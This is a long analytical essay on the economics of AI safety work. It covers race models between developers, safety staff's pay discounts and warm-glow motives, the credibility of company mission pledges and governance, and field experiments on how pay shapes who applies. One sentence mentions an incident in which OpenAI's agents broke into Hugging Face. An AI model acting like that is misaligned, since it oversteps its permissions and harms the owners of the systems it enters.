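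Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, a runner-up who accepts defeat has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than 0.2, so it accepts defeat.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, accepting defeat would be worth 0.24 to the runner-up. But the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3, so it would cut safety and overtake. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity, here 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead shrank to 0.1, its safety level would fall to about 0.17 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 83 per cent.

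*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances of winning encourages its competitors to do the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, and that extra teams could add to it. The model leaves out repeated releases, customers and regulators, so it describes one pressure on developers but doesn't measure how strong that pressure is in practice.

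Recent papers reach different conclusions about how much fear of a shared disaster slows a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared disaster does not affect the players' decisions. In the simplest case, a launch has a 10 per cent chance of ruining both developers, whoever launches. A developer that is certain its rival will launch faces that 10 per cent chance whether or not it launches first, so the prospect of ruin, however severe, gives it no reason to wait.

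That reasoning assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies. The paper describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It then argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that the prize may be smaller than it looks, so racing is not in the racer's own interest.

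Competition can make people careless even when they alone bear the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk to the player who chose it, capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also reflected their early choices, their opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind. Although the players, unlike executives, had no board to answer to, the experiment suggests that making developers pay for the harm they cause would not be enough to stop a race.

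The economist Li Gan reaches a similar conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). He models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that set the same research effort for all three.

Gan separates the effect of the public-good problem from the effect of the contest. Developers in his model prefer earlier rewards, so a month's delay loses them 0.25 per cent of their stake. If they acted together, they would accept the delay whenever it reduced the accumulated risk by more than that. (Risk here is a rate added up over time, which differs slightly from a probability.) A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it would accept the delay only if the reduction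 exceeded 0.75 per cent. At the racing pace, a month's delay would reduce the risk by 8.3 per cent. A developer that still refuses to delay must have another reason to hurry, which in the model is the commercial prize for arriving first.

In Gan's model, the prize's share of the added risk from racing depends on the assumptions. With his baseline of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Averaging this with the result of removing the public-good problem first gives the contest a 65 per cent share. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed racing speed and describes the numbers as a scenario, so they are not evidence of how strongly the prize motivates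 any real company.

His results suggest that larger safety teams are unlikely to make up for speed. When he requires every developer to raise the share of its computing used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent under the common rule. Part of this difference comes from an assumption of diminishing returns, under which five times as much computing makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. If additional safety staff were more productive than that, hiring them would reduce the risk further.

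### How developers use the argument

Anthropic has used this reasoning to explain why it won't slow down alone. In 2023 it committed to pausing development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, and in February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post.

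When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he said Anthropic would, on its own, give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination between developers. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could look like a cartel.

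thezvi reads the prospectus the same way. On his reading, Anthropic will accept the evaluators but thinks the rest of the plan is no good unless the whole industry joins in. The passages that news outlets have quoted make narrower claims. One, in Yeni Şafak, warns that Anthropic's precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. That gives a reason to expect restraint to be costly, which is some way from showing that restraint by one company is useless.

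Gan's model partly supports the company. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, which reduces risk across the industry, but much less than a common rule would. The model also gives little reason to expect much from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed that September. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

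Developers' behaviour does not fit the collective-action argument neatly. Dagens PS points out that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's call. Anthropic replied that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. It may also have had private reasons, since another incident so soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face would have harmed the company.

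Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse, but asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. He also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A leading company may well gain from an agreement that keeps competitors in their current order. The proposal could still be good, but that possible gain is a reason to have someone other than the developers set the limits.

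The argument also applies to only part of what safety staff do. A developer that would lose its market if it paused alone can still publish its safety research, test its models properly and hire more evaluators, and it would lose far less by doing so.

### Pure altruism, warm glow and the replacement

An employee who takes a lower-paid safety job also pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Free-riding is open to her too, since she could take the better-paid job and let someone else do the safety work. (It can also keep witnesses to a danger silent, each hoping that another will report it.)

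The economist James Andreoni studied a similar choice, giving to charity, in papers published around 1990. He used the term "pure altruist" for someone who cares how much good gets done but not who does it. If the government taxes her $100 and gives it to her favourite charity, she cuts her own donation by $100, because the charity still receives the same total. Real donors generally cut their gifts by less. Andreoni proposed that people also get a "warm glow", or satisfaction from contributing themselves, and he called this mix of motives "impure altruism".

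In a safety job, the replacement has the same role as the government grant. Suppose the researcher whose work is worth $3 million a year to others values a dollar of benefit to them as much as five cents of her own. She would give up 5 per cent of $3 million, or $150,000 a year, to make sure the work gets done. But if she turns the job down and the developer hires someone 90 per cent as good, others lose only $300,000 of benefit a year, so a pure altruist would give up no more than $15,000 a year to take the job.

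Suppose she gives up $100,000 anyway. Pure altruism can still explain it if one of her values or beliefs is very different from those in the example.

| What would have to be different | In the example | Needed to justify $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight she gives to other people's benefit | 5% | 33% |
| How well the replacement would do the job | 90% as well | 33% as well |
| Total benefit of the work | $3 million | $20 million |

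Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is quite likely could make a large sacrifice out of pure altruism, whether or not the belief is correct. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe is worth $20 million, and some people at AI developers think the chance is high. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

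Without such beliefs, a large sacrifice points to warm glow or commitment, unless a later financial reward explains it. Neither motive depends much on the replacement. A researcher who values the warm glow at $85,000 would give up the full $100,000, because she would not get that satisfaction from a substitute's work. If someone had promised to do the work, a stranger doing it would not fulfill her promise.

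The 90 per cent figure may also be too high. The leading developers have perhaps a hundred technical safety specialists, so a post could stay empty for months, and the full $150,000 applies until it is filled. A good replacement might also leave another safety job to take this one, which would move the loss to her old team.

Staff who make models more powerful can use the same reasoning to justify their work. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said when he resigned in September 2026 that researchers at the companies know the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Anyone who accepts replaceability as a reason to keep building should also accept that an easily replaced safety researcher does less good than her job description suggests, because replaceability reduces the apparent effect of both harmful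 and useful work.

Pure altruists and people who work for the warm glow should react differently when a rival team publishes the result they were working towards. A pure altruist would be pleased and look for something else that needed doing. Someone working for the warm glow would be disappointed, but so would a researcher who cared only about her reputation. Pure altruists and people who work for the warm glow should also react differently when executives ignore a safety team's findings. A pure altruist would have little reason to stay once her work stopped making a difference, while someone working for the warm glow might stay for years if she still felt that she was contributing.

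## Joining for the mission: pay discounts and the employer's promise

Someone who cares about what safety work does for other people should be willing to do it for less than she could earn in the best-paid job open to her. The income she gives up is her pay discount. Her employer can count on this discount only while she believes that the employer shares her aims and will keep sharing them after she joins.

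### What a shared mission is worth to an employer

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) models an employer, an employee and a project that either succeeds or fails. The employee chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort reduces her payoff by e²/2, so each further increase reduces it by more than the last. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the employee, on top of her pay. θ is positive only if she cares about a mission and her employer pursues one. The employer can't observe her effort but can see whether the project succeeded, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus b for success.

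A success brings her b + θ. Extra effort raises her expected reward at the rate b + θ and her cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b from each success, so its expected profit is (π − b)(b + θ) minus the fixed wage. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less from each one. Profit is highest when b = (π − θ)/2, which makes her effort (π + θ)/2. If she values success more than the employer does, it pays no bonus.

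Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. The table compares an employee who works only for pay with one who shares the mission.

| | Works only for pay (θ = 0) | Shares the mission (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Effort, and so the chance of success | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bonus the employer expects to pay | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Employer's expected profit before the fixed wage | 0.16 | 0.49 |
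| Employee's expected gain after effort, before the fixed wage | 0.08 | 0.245 |

The employee who shares the mission succeeds nearly twice as often and costs less than half as much in bonuses. She is also better off than the other employee, because she values the successes themselves. (Besley and Ghatak assume that π + θ is below 1. These figures break that assumption, but the formulas still hold because effort stays below 1.)

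The formulas apply only while neither employee has a better offer. Suppose a rival now offers each of them a job worth 0.32 after the cost of effort, and that the fixed wage is zero. To keep the employee who works only for pay, the employer must raise her bonus to 0.8, the full value of a success to the employer. A bonus of 0.2 is enough to keep the employee who shares the mission, and the difference of 0.6 equals that employee's θ. So when rivals raise their pay, an employer with a mission has to raise its own pay too, but it can pay less than they do by the amount its staff value the mission.

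Besley and Ghatak find some support for this in American hospitals. Earlier studies had found that for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals, and that top managers' pay at nonprofits had become more closely tied to financial results as competition increased. The model explains both findings, but the studies came first, so this is a weaker test than a successful prediction would be.

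Pay data can mislead here. If organisations differ only in how much their staff care, those that pay smaller bonuses will get at least as much effort, and usually more. It would be easy to conclude that bonuses discourage effort. In the model, though, a bigger bonus always makes any given employee work harder, and the pattern comes entirely from who works where. (Besley and Ghatak assume that pay leaves θ itself unchanged.)

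### Paying for accidents that do not happen

The model also assumes that the employer can recognise success. A safety team often succeeds by preventing an accident, and a year without one looks much the same whether the team was careful or lucky. Suppose the chance of a serious accident each year is 2 per cent with careless work and 1 per cent with careful work. A bonus for each accident-free year would go to careless staff 98 per cent of the time and to careful staff 99 per cent. If an employee would need $10,000 to make up for the effort of taking care, the bonus would have to be $1 million to make that effort worthwhile.

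An employer might instead reward something it can count, such as completed tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that this can be worse than no bonus, because a bonus for one task draws an employee's attention away from her other tasks. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

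An evaluator who works 40 hours a week might produce $100 of value for her employer in each hour of routine tests and $300 in each hour spent looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. On a salary, she splits her time evenly and produces $8,000 of value a week. If a bonus for each routine test leads her to spend 35 hours on tests and 5 on the search, the value falls to $5,000, and the employer also pays the bonus.

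Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could then pay bonuses to engineers whose classifiers block a measured share of attacks, and fixed salaries to researchers who look for unknown dangers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can encourage a task by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. By that reasoning, evaluators should not get a bonus for meeting a launch date. Company shares pose the same problem, since a successful launch may raise their price and an evaluator's job may require her to delay a launch.

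A fixed salary works best if the employee would do the unmeasured work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that no bonus is needed in the extreme case where she and her employer want exactly the same thing. A shared mission is therefore more valuable to an employer in safety work than in jobs where output is easy to count. Small bonuses on a safety team don't prove that its members accept a pay discount, because a sensible employer would avoid large bonuses there even if its staff cared only about money.

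### Scientists who accepted less

A modest salary may only mean that the employee had no better offer. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, avoids this problem by comparing the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received before accepting one. Stern examined whether the jobs that let them take part in science, for example by publishing their research, paid less.

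An invented example shows why it matters to compare offers made to the same person. Ana, a top researcher, has two offers of $180,000 a year from employers that would let her publish and one of $200,000 from an employer that would not. Ben, a weaker researcher, has one offer of $100,000 with publishing and two of $120,000 without. Each would have to give up $20,000 a year to publish. Yet the offers with publishing average about $153,000 and the others about $147,000, because the employers that allow publishing mostly want people like Ana. Comparing only the averages would therefore wrongly suggest that publishing comes with higher pay.

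Stern found that employers offered the same scientist lower pay for jobs that involved more science, even when he left out academic jobs. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, as it does for Ana and Ben.

The study is good evidence that skilled people will give up income for features of a job, but it doesn't establish why. A biologist might enjoy research, or she might want publications to help her get her next job. The discount could therefore reflect E or C in the earlier sum, and neither requires any concern for other people. Safety researchers who can publish may accept lower pay for the same reasons. Stern's method would still work well at AI developers. The most useful comparison would be between safety and product offers from the same company to the same person, with the same freedom to publish, because the difference in pay could not then reflect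 her ability or the company's reputation.

### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered a small number of researchers much better-paid jobs in a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often approached people at rival companies himself, and some of the pay packages were enormous. If mission matters as much as some AI companies claim, we would expect many of their staff to have refused.

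Dario Amodei said on a podcast that some of Anthropic's staff had turned Meta down and "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to Mint. He argued that Meta was trying to buy alignment with Anthropic's mission, which he said "cannot be bought". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that Meta had hired a "few great people" but said none of OpenAI's best had accepted, TechRepublic reports. Neither outlet names anyone who refused, but they do name two people who reportedly went from Anthropic to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Both had previously spent years at Meta, so they may have been returning to colleagues and work they liked as well as accepting more money.

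Both chief executives had reasons to describe events this way. Altman's claim is nearly impossible to check, because he decides who counts as the best. With his claim, Amodei tells Anthropic's staff that their colleagues are loyal and tells applicants that money is the wrong reason to come. The claim also supports his refusal to match Meta's offers. He said it would be unfair for an employee whom Zuckerberg happened to pick to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. That argument may be sincere, but it is also very convenient, because it saves Anthropic money. If the employee earns $600,000, matching an offer ten times as large would cost an extra $5.4 million a year, and giving the same raise to twenty equally skilled colleagues would bring the total to about $113 million.

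Retention figures are more useful than the executives' statements, though they don't isolate the mission either. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that 80 per cent of the staff Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It published those figures in May 2025, before Meta's summer recruiting, so they don't show how people responded to Meta's offers. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is also very small for a company whose mission is supposed to be its main distinction.

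SignalFire's later figures, which Mint reported that August, show that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI and 2.07 at Meta. A company that hires quickly can have a high ratio even if many people leave. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that people prefer whichever company has the most exciting model at the time. That would be a wide incentive, since people gain status and interesting work by joining the leader.

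Even refusing a rival's offer is weak evidence of a pay discount if the person's current shares are rising quickly. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* puts the valuation at just under $1 trillion after a later funding round. Without dilution from new shares, a stake worth $4 million at the first valuation would have been worth more than $20 million at the second. An engineer with that stake who expected such growth and refused $15 million from Meta would have been choosing the option they expected to pay more.

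As with commitment, whether an employee gave something up depends on what she expected at the time. She did if she thought her shares were fairly priced or if she held hardly any. The best evidence would therefore come from recent hires, who had few shares to lose, and from people who left for universities or nonprofits that offered no shares.

Axios reported that by August 2026 several researchers Meta had spent heavily to recruit had left, some for OpenAI. High pay did not keep them, although some may have had better offers. Axios also cites an unnamed source who said Amodei was worried that new staff were coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. If the source is right, Amodei is less confident about their motives in private than in public. None of these reports separates safety staff from other researchers.

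### Who keeps the discount

Mission-minded employees have another reason to hesitate before accepting low pay, because the money they give up may not go to the mission. Suppose ten safety researchers each accept $100,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere. The developer saves $1 million a year, which is the cost of an eleventh researcher in the earlier example. If the developer hires one, the savings fund more safety work, but if it promotes a new product or pays the money out as profit, the savings benefit the owners instead.

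Unpaid effort raises the same problem. An owner who expects the team to work long hours to finish a set of tests can leave a post vacant and get the same amount of testing for less money. In *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision* (2000), the economist Patrick Francois sets out conditions under which a government bureaucracy can get more of this effort from its staff than a profit-making firm can. A private owner keeps whatever the extra effort saves, and so has a reason to cut other spending in response, while a bureaucrat can't keep the savings. Staff who understand this will donate effort to the bureaucracy but withhold it from the firm.

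In *Not-For-Profit Provision of Public Services*, Francois (2003) makes a related point about nonprofits in childcare, medicine and education. He argues that concern for a service motivates extra effort only if workers believe the effort changes what people finally receive. This applies most clearly to pure altruists, since someone who works for the warm glow may keep making the effort even if the owner keeps the savings.

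Staff at AI developers hold shares, so they are also part-owners, and some of what the company saves by paying them less comes back to them. Some also believe that their company's commercial success makes AI safer overall, and they might be content for their pay discount to fund a faster product. Those who doubt this would want to know how the company spends the savings.

The employer may also change the mission itself. In an extension of their model, Besley and Ghatak let the employer and the employee prefer different missions on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 0, the employer's ideal, means releasing models as quickly as possible, and 1, the employee's ideal, means releasing them only after they pass every test. A success is worth 0.8 to the employer and 0.6 to the employee at their respective ideals, and each value falls by half the square of the mission's distance from that ideal.

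If the employer pursues its own ideal, a success is still worth 0.8 to it but only 0.1 to her. It pays a bonus of 0.35, her effort is 0.45, and its profit is about 0.20. At the midpoint, a success is worth 0.675 to the employer and 0.475 to her. The bonus falls to 0.1, her effort rises to 0.575, and the profit rises to about 0.33. The employer therefore gains by promising the compromise. But once she has done the work, it gains more by breaking the promise, because a success is worth more to it at its own ideal. If she expects this, she will put in less effort, and both will be worse off than if the promise had been credible.

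Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain nonprofit status as a way to make such promises credible. Suppose an owner could save $10 million by cutting promised work after people have committed themselves, but the damage to his conscience and reputation would be as bad for him as losing $5 million. The owner of an ordinary firm comes out $5 million ahead, so he cuts the work. The head of a nonprofit is not allowed to take the $10 million as profit. If the best he can do is spend it on comfortable offices that he values at $3 million, he keeps his promise, because the offices are worth less to him than the $5 million in damage.

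Nonprofit status makes breaking a promise less profitable for the person in charge, which is what matters to a prospective employee, but it doesn't guarantee that the money reaches the mission. Glaeser and Shleifer cite Californian nonprofit hospitals that saved the windfalls they received from the government. Besley and Ghatak add that nonprofit status would make no difference if an employer could write the mission into an enforceable contract.

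### Whether the promises bind

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement protects directors who spend money on safety at shareholders' expense, but it leaves the balance largely to them. Profits still belong to the shareholders, so the status doesn't remove the temptation that Glaeser and Shleifer describe. Staff can't sue as employees to enforce the balance, because Delaware law reserves such lawsuits for shareholders with large enough holdings.

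Anthropic has therefore added other safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of shares in Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they control | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
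| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |

The trust is the part that most resembles a nonprofit's board. Its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, so they gain nothing from a more profitable decision. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can replace most of the directors, who have that power. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

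However, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most influence have also promised to give the most away. This unusual feature is a rather good one by Francois's reasoning, since these employees would keep less of any profit from a broken promise. But they hold those votes alongside the founders, and staff who disagree with the founders have no comparable power to stop them.

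The founders' voting share keeps outside investors from forcing the company to cut its safety work. Besley and Ghatak predict that staff will work less hard if funders can impose a different mission, so the voting share has some value to employees, though it doesn't protect them from the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had not previously had extra voting power, so staff who joined earlier accepted their jobs under a different balance of control.

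The founders' incentives offer some reassurance. They have pledged 80 per cent of their shares in Anthropic to charity, so a founder who honours the pledge keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar his shares gain. But if he cares about the charities, he still has a reason to want the other 80 cents. The Straits Times also reports the company's claim that it gave up image and video generation to direct computing power to its research and safety priorities. That decision may also have made commercial sense, since it left more computing power for products Anthropic already sold.

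OpenAI's history shows how far a structure can change after people have joined. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, the arrangement Glaeser and Shleifer would expect to reassure staff most. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, now a foundation, kept a large minority of the shares and the right to appoint the board. A researcher who accepted lower pay in 2016 because no owner could profit from her work would have seen the limit on investors' returns removed nine years later. She might have received valuable shares by then, which would make up for the lower pay but not for the change of mission.

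Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause was a more specific promise than any of these structures. It could give someone who feared a race a good reason to join Anthropic instead of a competitor, perhaps for less money. The company was already a public benefit corporation and had its trust when it dropped the pledge, and neither prevented the change. The trustees may have agreed with it, and so may many employees, if they accepted the argument that stopping alone would achieve little. For those who had joined because of the pledge, θ fell after they had decided, as in the example with two missions.

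A company is unlikely to keep its promise just to preserve the pay discount. Glass.ai counts 119 safety staff at Anthropic. If each gave up $100,000 a year, the company would save $11.9 million. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11 per cent, which works out to about $20 million of operating profit a day. The year's discount would be worth less than one day's profit. If all of the company's roughly 5,300 employees accepted the same discount, it would be worth $530 million, or about 26 days' profit. Safety staff have more influence if the rest of the workforce also cares about the promise, or if they are hard to replace.

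Staff who share a mission may also resist changes to it. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) count this as a drawback because it can entrench conservatism in a bureaucracy. At an AI developer it could be useful, since a company that has recruited people for their caution will find it harder to abandon caution later.

A developer that wanted to bind itself could put the promise in its employment contracts. For example, all of an employee's unvested shares could vest immediately if the company dropped a named safety commitment. The employee could then leave without losing them, and the company would have to weigh the possible loss of its safety team before dropping the commitment.

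## What high pay does to who applies and why they work

Raising pay for safety staff may change a developer's team in two ways. Different people may apply, which economists call selection. Existing staff may also come to care less about the work or the good it does, which is called crowding out. Suppose a company doubles the pay of ten researchers who would all have done their jobs for half their old salary. If they lose interest in the work because of the raise, crowding out has occurred. The team has changed through selection alone if those ten stay as keen as before but the next ten people join only for the money.

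Press accounts of Dario Amodei's worry about money have confused its effect on who applies with its effect on why existing staff work. Axios reported a worry about new recruits. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), which relied on Axios, described a concern about whether the company could keep employees who believed in its mission. Better interviews might screen out applicants who want only money, but they can't change the motives of people who joined years ago.

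### Three experiments on who applies

Ordinary pay data can't isolate the effect of pay on who applies, because employers that pay more also differ in other ways. Economists avoided this problem in three field experiments by randomly varying what potential applicants heard about the rewards of a job.

In 2011 the Mexican government needed to hire 350 public employees for a development programme, according to *State of Science State Capacity* (2018). In an experiment described in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned recruitment sites to announce a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Exams measured applicants' intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher salary attracted applicants who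 were more able and more inclined towards public sector work, so the study found no sign that money drew the wrong people. Higher pay also made people more likely to accept an offer. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent rise in pay increased the number of people willing to take the job by about 2 per cent.

The results were less encouraging in Uganda, where BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village health promoters. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the monthly earnings that potential applicants heard about. The recruitment experiment covered 4,863 potential applicants, and a separate experiment with 6,845 women tested how pay affected their view of the job. The higher earnings figure attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But people thought the better-paid job did less for the community,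 and those who cared most about helping others, who tended to stay longer and perform better, were discouraged from applying.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia, where the government was creating a new job, community health assistant, whose main task is visiting rural households. The researchers randomly split 48 districts into two groups. Recruitment posters in one group promised a career and named the better-paid jobs, such as nurse, that recruits could move up to. Posters in the other asked readers whether they wanted to serve their community. Neither mentioned a salary. Of the 2,457 applicants, 1,585 came to an interview and answered a questionnaire. Local panels then chose two people for each health post, giving most weight to exam results.

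| Average score | Career posters | Community posters |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, everyone interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exams, those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Concern for the community, everyone interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Concern for the community, those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career posters attracted people with better exam results. According to the paper's abstract, they also attracted applicants who were less public-spirited, but the gap between 2.34 and 2.51 could easily be due to chance. There was no gap among the applicants the panels chose.

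Recruits from the career districts then made 29 per cent more household visits over 18 months, about 94 more than the other group's average of 319. The share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower in the communities they served. These recruits were no more likely to leave than the others. All the recruits had received the same information about promotion during a year of training, so the difference probably came from who had applied. Ashraf and colleagues can't entirely rule out that some people who had signed up to serve their community became less motivated when they learned that the job was a step in a career.

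### Why the results differ

In Uganda, the advertised reward changed what people thought the job was for. The job combined commercial work with health promotion, so a woman reading about it couldn't easily tell how much it would help her neighbours, and she might reasonably take high earnings to mean it was mostly business. In Zambia, the reward was promotion to jobs such as nursing, which also help people. In Mexico, applicants probably learned little about a government post's purpose from its salary.

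Applicants to an AI developer might take a generous salary for safety evaluators as proof that the company is serious about danger. But if most of the package is shares that gain value when products sell, they might conclude that the evaluators are there to help sell those products. A developer could test this with Deserranno's method. It would describe the same safety job to random groups of researchers, vary the pay package between groups, and ask each group how much good they thought the job would do.

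The experiments also differ in how much choice the employer had. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each position and could pick those who were both able and public-spirited. Ashraf and colleagues explain that an able person can earn more elsewhere, so if she applies for a modestly paid public job, she must care about it a lot.

Suppose three researchers could earn $160,000, $200,000 and $230,000 a year in jobs that do no particular good. A safety job is open to all three, and nobody values the good it does at more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how much each would have to value that good to apply.

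| Best alternative | Safety job pays $150,000 | Safety job pays $180,000 | Safety job pays $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | $10,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| $230,000 | Would not apply | $50,000 | Nothing |

Raising pay from $150,000 to $180,000 attracts some people who care less, but it also attracts the ablest researcher, who applies only if she cares as much as anyone does. An employer that hires the ablest applicant therefore still gets someone who cares. According to Ashraf and colleagues, this is what happened in Zambia. At $400,000 the job pays more than any alternative, so an applicant's ability is no longer evidence of her motive.

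Frontier developers are in the third column when compared with universities and most nonprofits, so the reassuring result from Zambia may not apply to them. They are closer to the first two columns when compared with each other. A researcher who turns down a higher offer from a rival developer to take a safety job reveals something about her motives, even if her salary is high.

### Whether payment weakens the motive

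The best-known claim that pay changes who comes forward and why is about blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He argued that payment discouraged people from giving and made the supply less safe, since people who needed the money had a reason to hide their illnesses. But the two countries differed in many other ways, and he did not run an experiment.

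The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross to test the effect of rewards on blood donation. *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) combines a field experiment with records from nearly 14,000 blood drives. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the proportion of donors who were ineligible to give. Much of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered no reward. In another trial, published in 2014, the economists offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Donations again rose with the amount, and the rewards neither raised nor lowered donations in the long term.

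Titmuss was partly right, though. For *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some Swedes about $7 to become blood donors. The offer made no clear difference to men, but it cut the number of women who agreed by almost half. When people could give the $7 to charity instead, the drop disappeared.

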